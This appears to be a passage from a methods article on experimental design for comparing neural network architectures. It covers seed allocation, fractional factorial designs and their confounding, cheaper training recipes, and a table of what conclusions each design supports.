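When training is expensive, researchers can spread single runs over many recipes and repeat only a few cells to estimate the noise. If each new recipe also costs something to set up, the best number of seeds per recipe is

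$$S = \frac{\sigma_\eta}{\sigma_I}\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of setting up a recipe}}{\text{cost of one run}}}$$

With the standard deviations of 2 and 3 points used above, two seeds per recipe are best if setting up a recipe takes as many resources as nine runs.

Researchers can also skip some combinations of settings. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) describes a design that tests five two-level factors, which are image properties such as orientation, in eight runs instead of 32. But the first two factors determine the level of the fourth, so the fourth factor's effect is confounded with their interaction. If the first two factors were architecture and optimiser and the fourth were augmentation, the design could not separate the effect of augmentation from the architecture-optimiser interaction.

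A safer approach is to train both architectures with the same subset of recipes. Eight recipes can cover five on-or-off training choices, which takes 16 runs instead of 64. These runs show the average gap and how each choice changes it, provided that the effect of one choice on the gap doesn't depend on another.

Shorter training saves more compute but may change how architectures rank. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in 15 hours with the A3 recipe and 110 hours with A1, on the same number of GPUs. ResNet-50's clear lead over DeiT-S with A3 disappears with A1. Researchers who use a short recipe as a substitute should check some of its rankings against full training.

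Huang tried to get more information from existing runs by using the validation loss a third of the way through training to explain part of the variation in final accuracy. This narrowed the margin of error in eight of nine comparisons, by up to 8.8%, when each architecture had 50 runs, but widened it in all nine with ten runs. The method addresses only random variation between runs, so it cannot make up for a training recipe that was not tested.

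Shared collections of checkpoints can help when a second run of a very large pretrained model is too expensive. Sellam and colleagues released 25 versions of BERT from separate pretraining runs, each of which took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. They stress that results from one checkpoint may not hold for the training procedure that produced it. Researchers who have only one checkpoint can still test it thoroughly. They can also run a crossed design on smaller models, but this requires assuming that the ordering of the architectures does not change with size.

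### Conclusions that each design permits

How much a study can conclude depends on what it varied. Windmann and colleagues, for example, kept the tuning budget and data split fixed, so the models that consistently led their forecasting benchmark are known to lead only under that budget and split. The table gives the corresponding limits for other common designs.

| What the study varied | What it held fixed | Strongest conclusion | What would overturn it |
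|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and recipe together, one run each | Tests | One checkpoint scores higher than the other on these tests | An error in the test procedure, or a gap within test-set noise |
| Architecture and recipe together, many seeds | Tests | One architecture-recipe pair is more robust on average | More seeds that remove the lead |
| Recipe and seed | Architecture, tests | The recipe changes this architecture's robustness | More seeds that remove the difference |
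| Architecture and seed | One shared recipe, tests | One architecture is more robust with this recipe | More seeds that remove or reverse the lead |
| Architecture, with a separate recipe search for each | Search ranges, tuning budget, tests | One architecture reaches a higher score with this amount of tuning | Repeated searches that reverse the order |
| Architecture, recipe and seed, fully crossed | Range of recipes, tests | One architecture leads on average over the range, and no tested recipe clearly reverses the order | For the average, more recipes that remove the lead; for the direction, one clear reversal within the range |
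| One component, recipe and seed | Rest of the network, range of recipes, tests | The component affects robustness in this network over the range | More recipes that remove the effect, or evidence that a side effect of the swap, such as extra computation, caused it |
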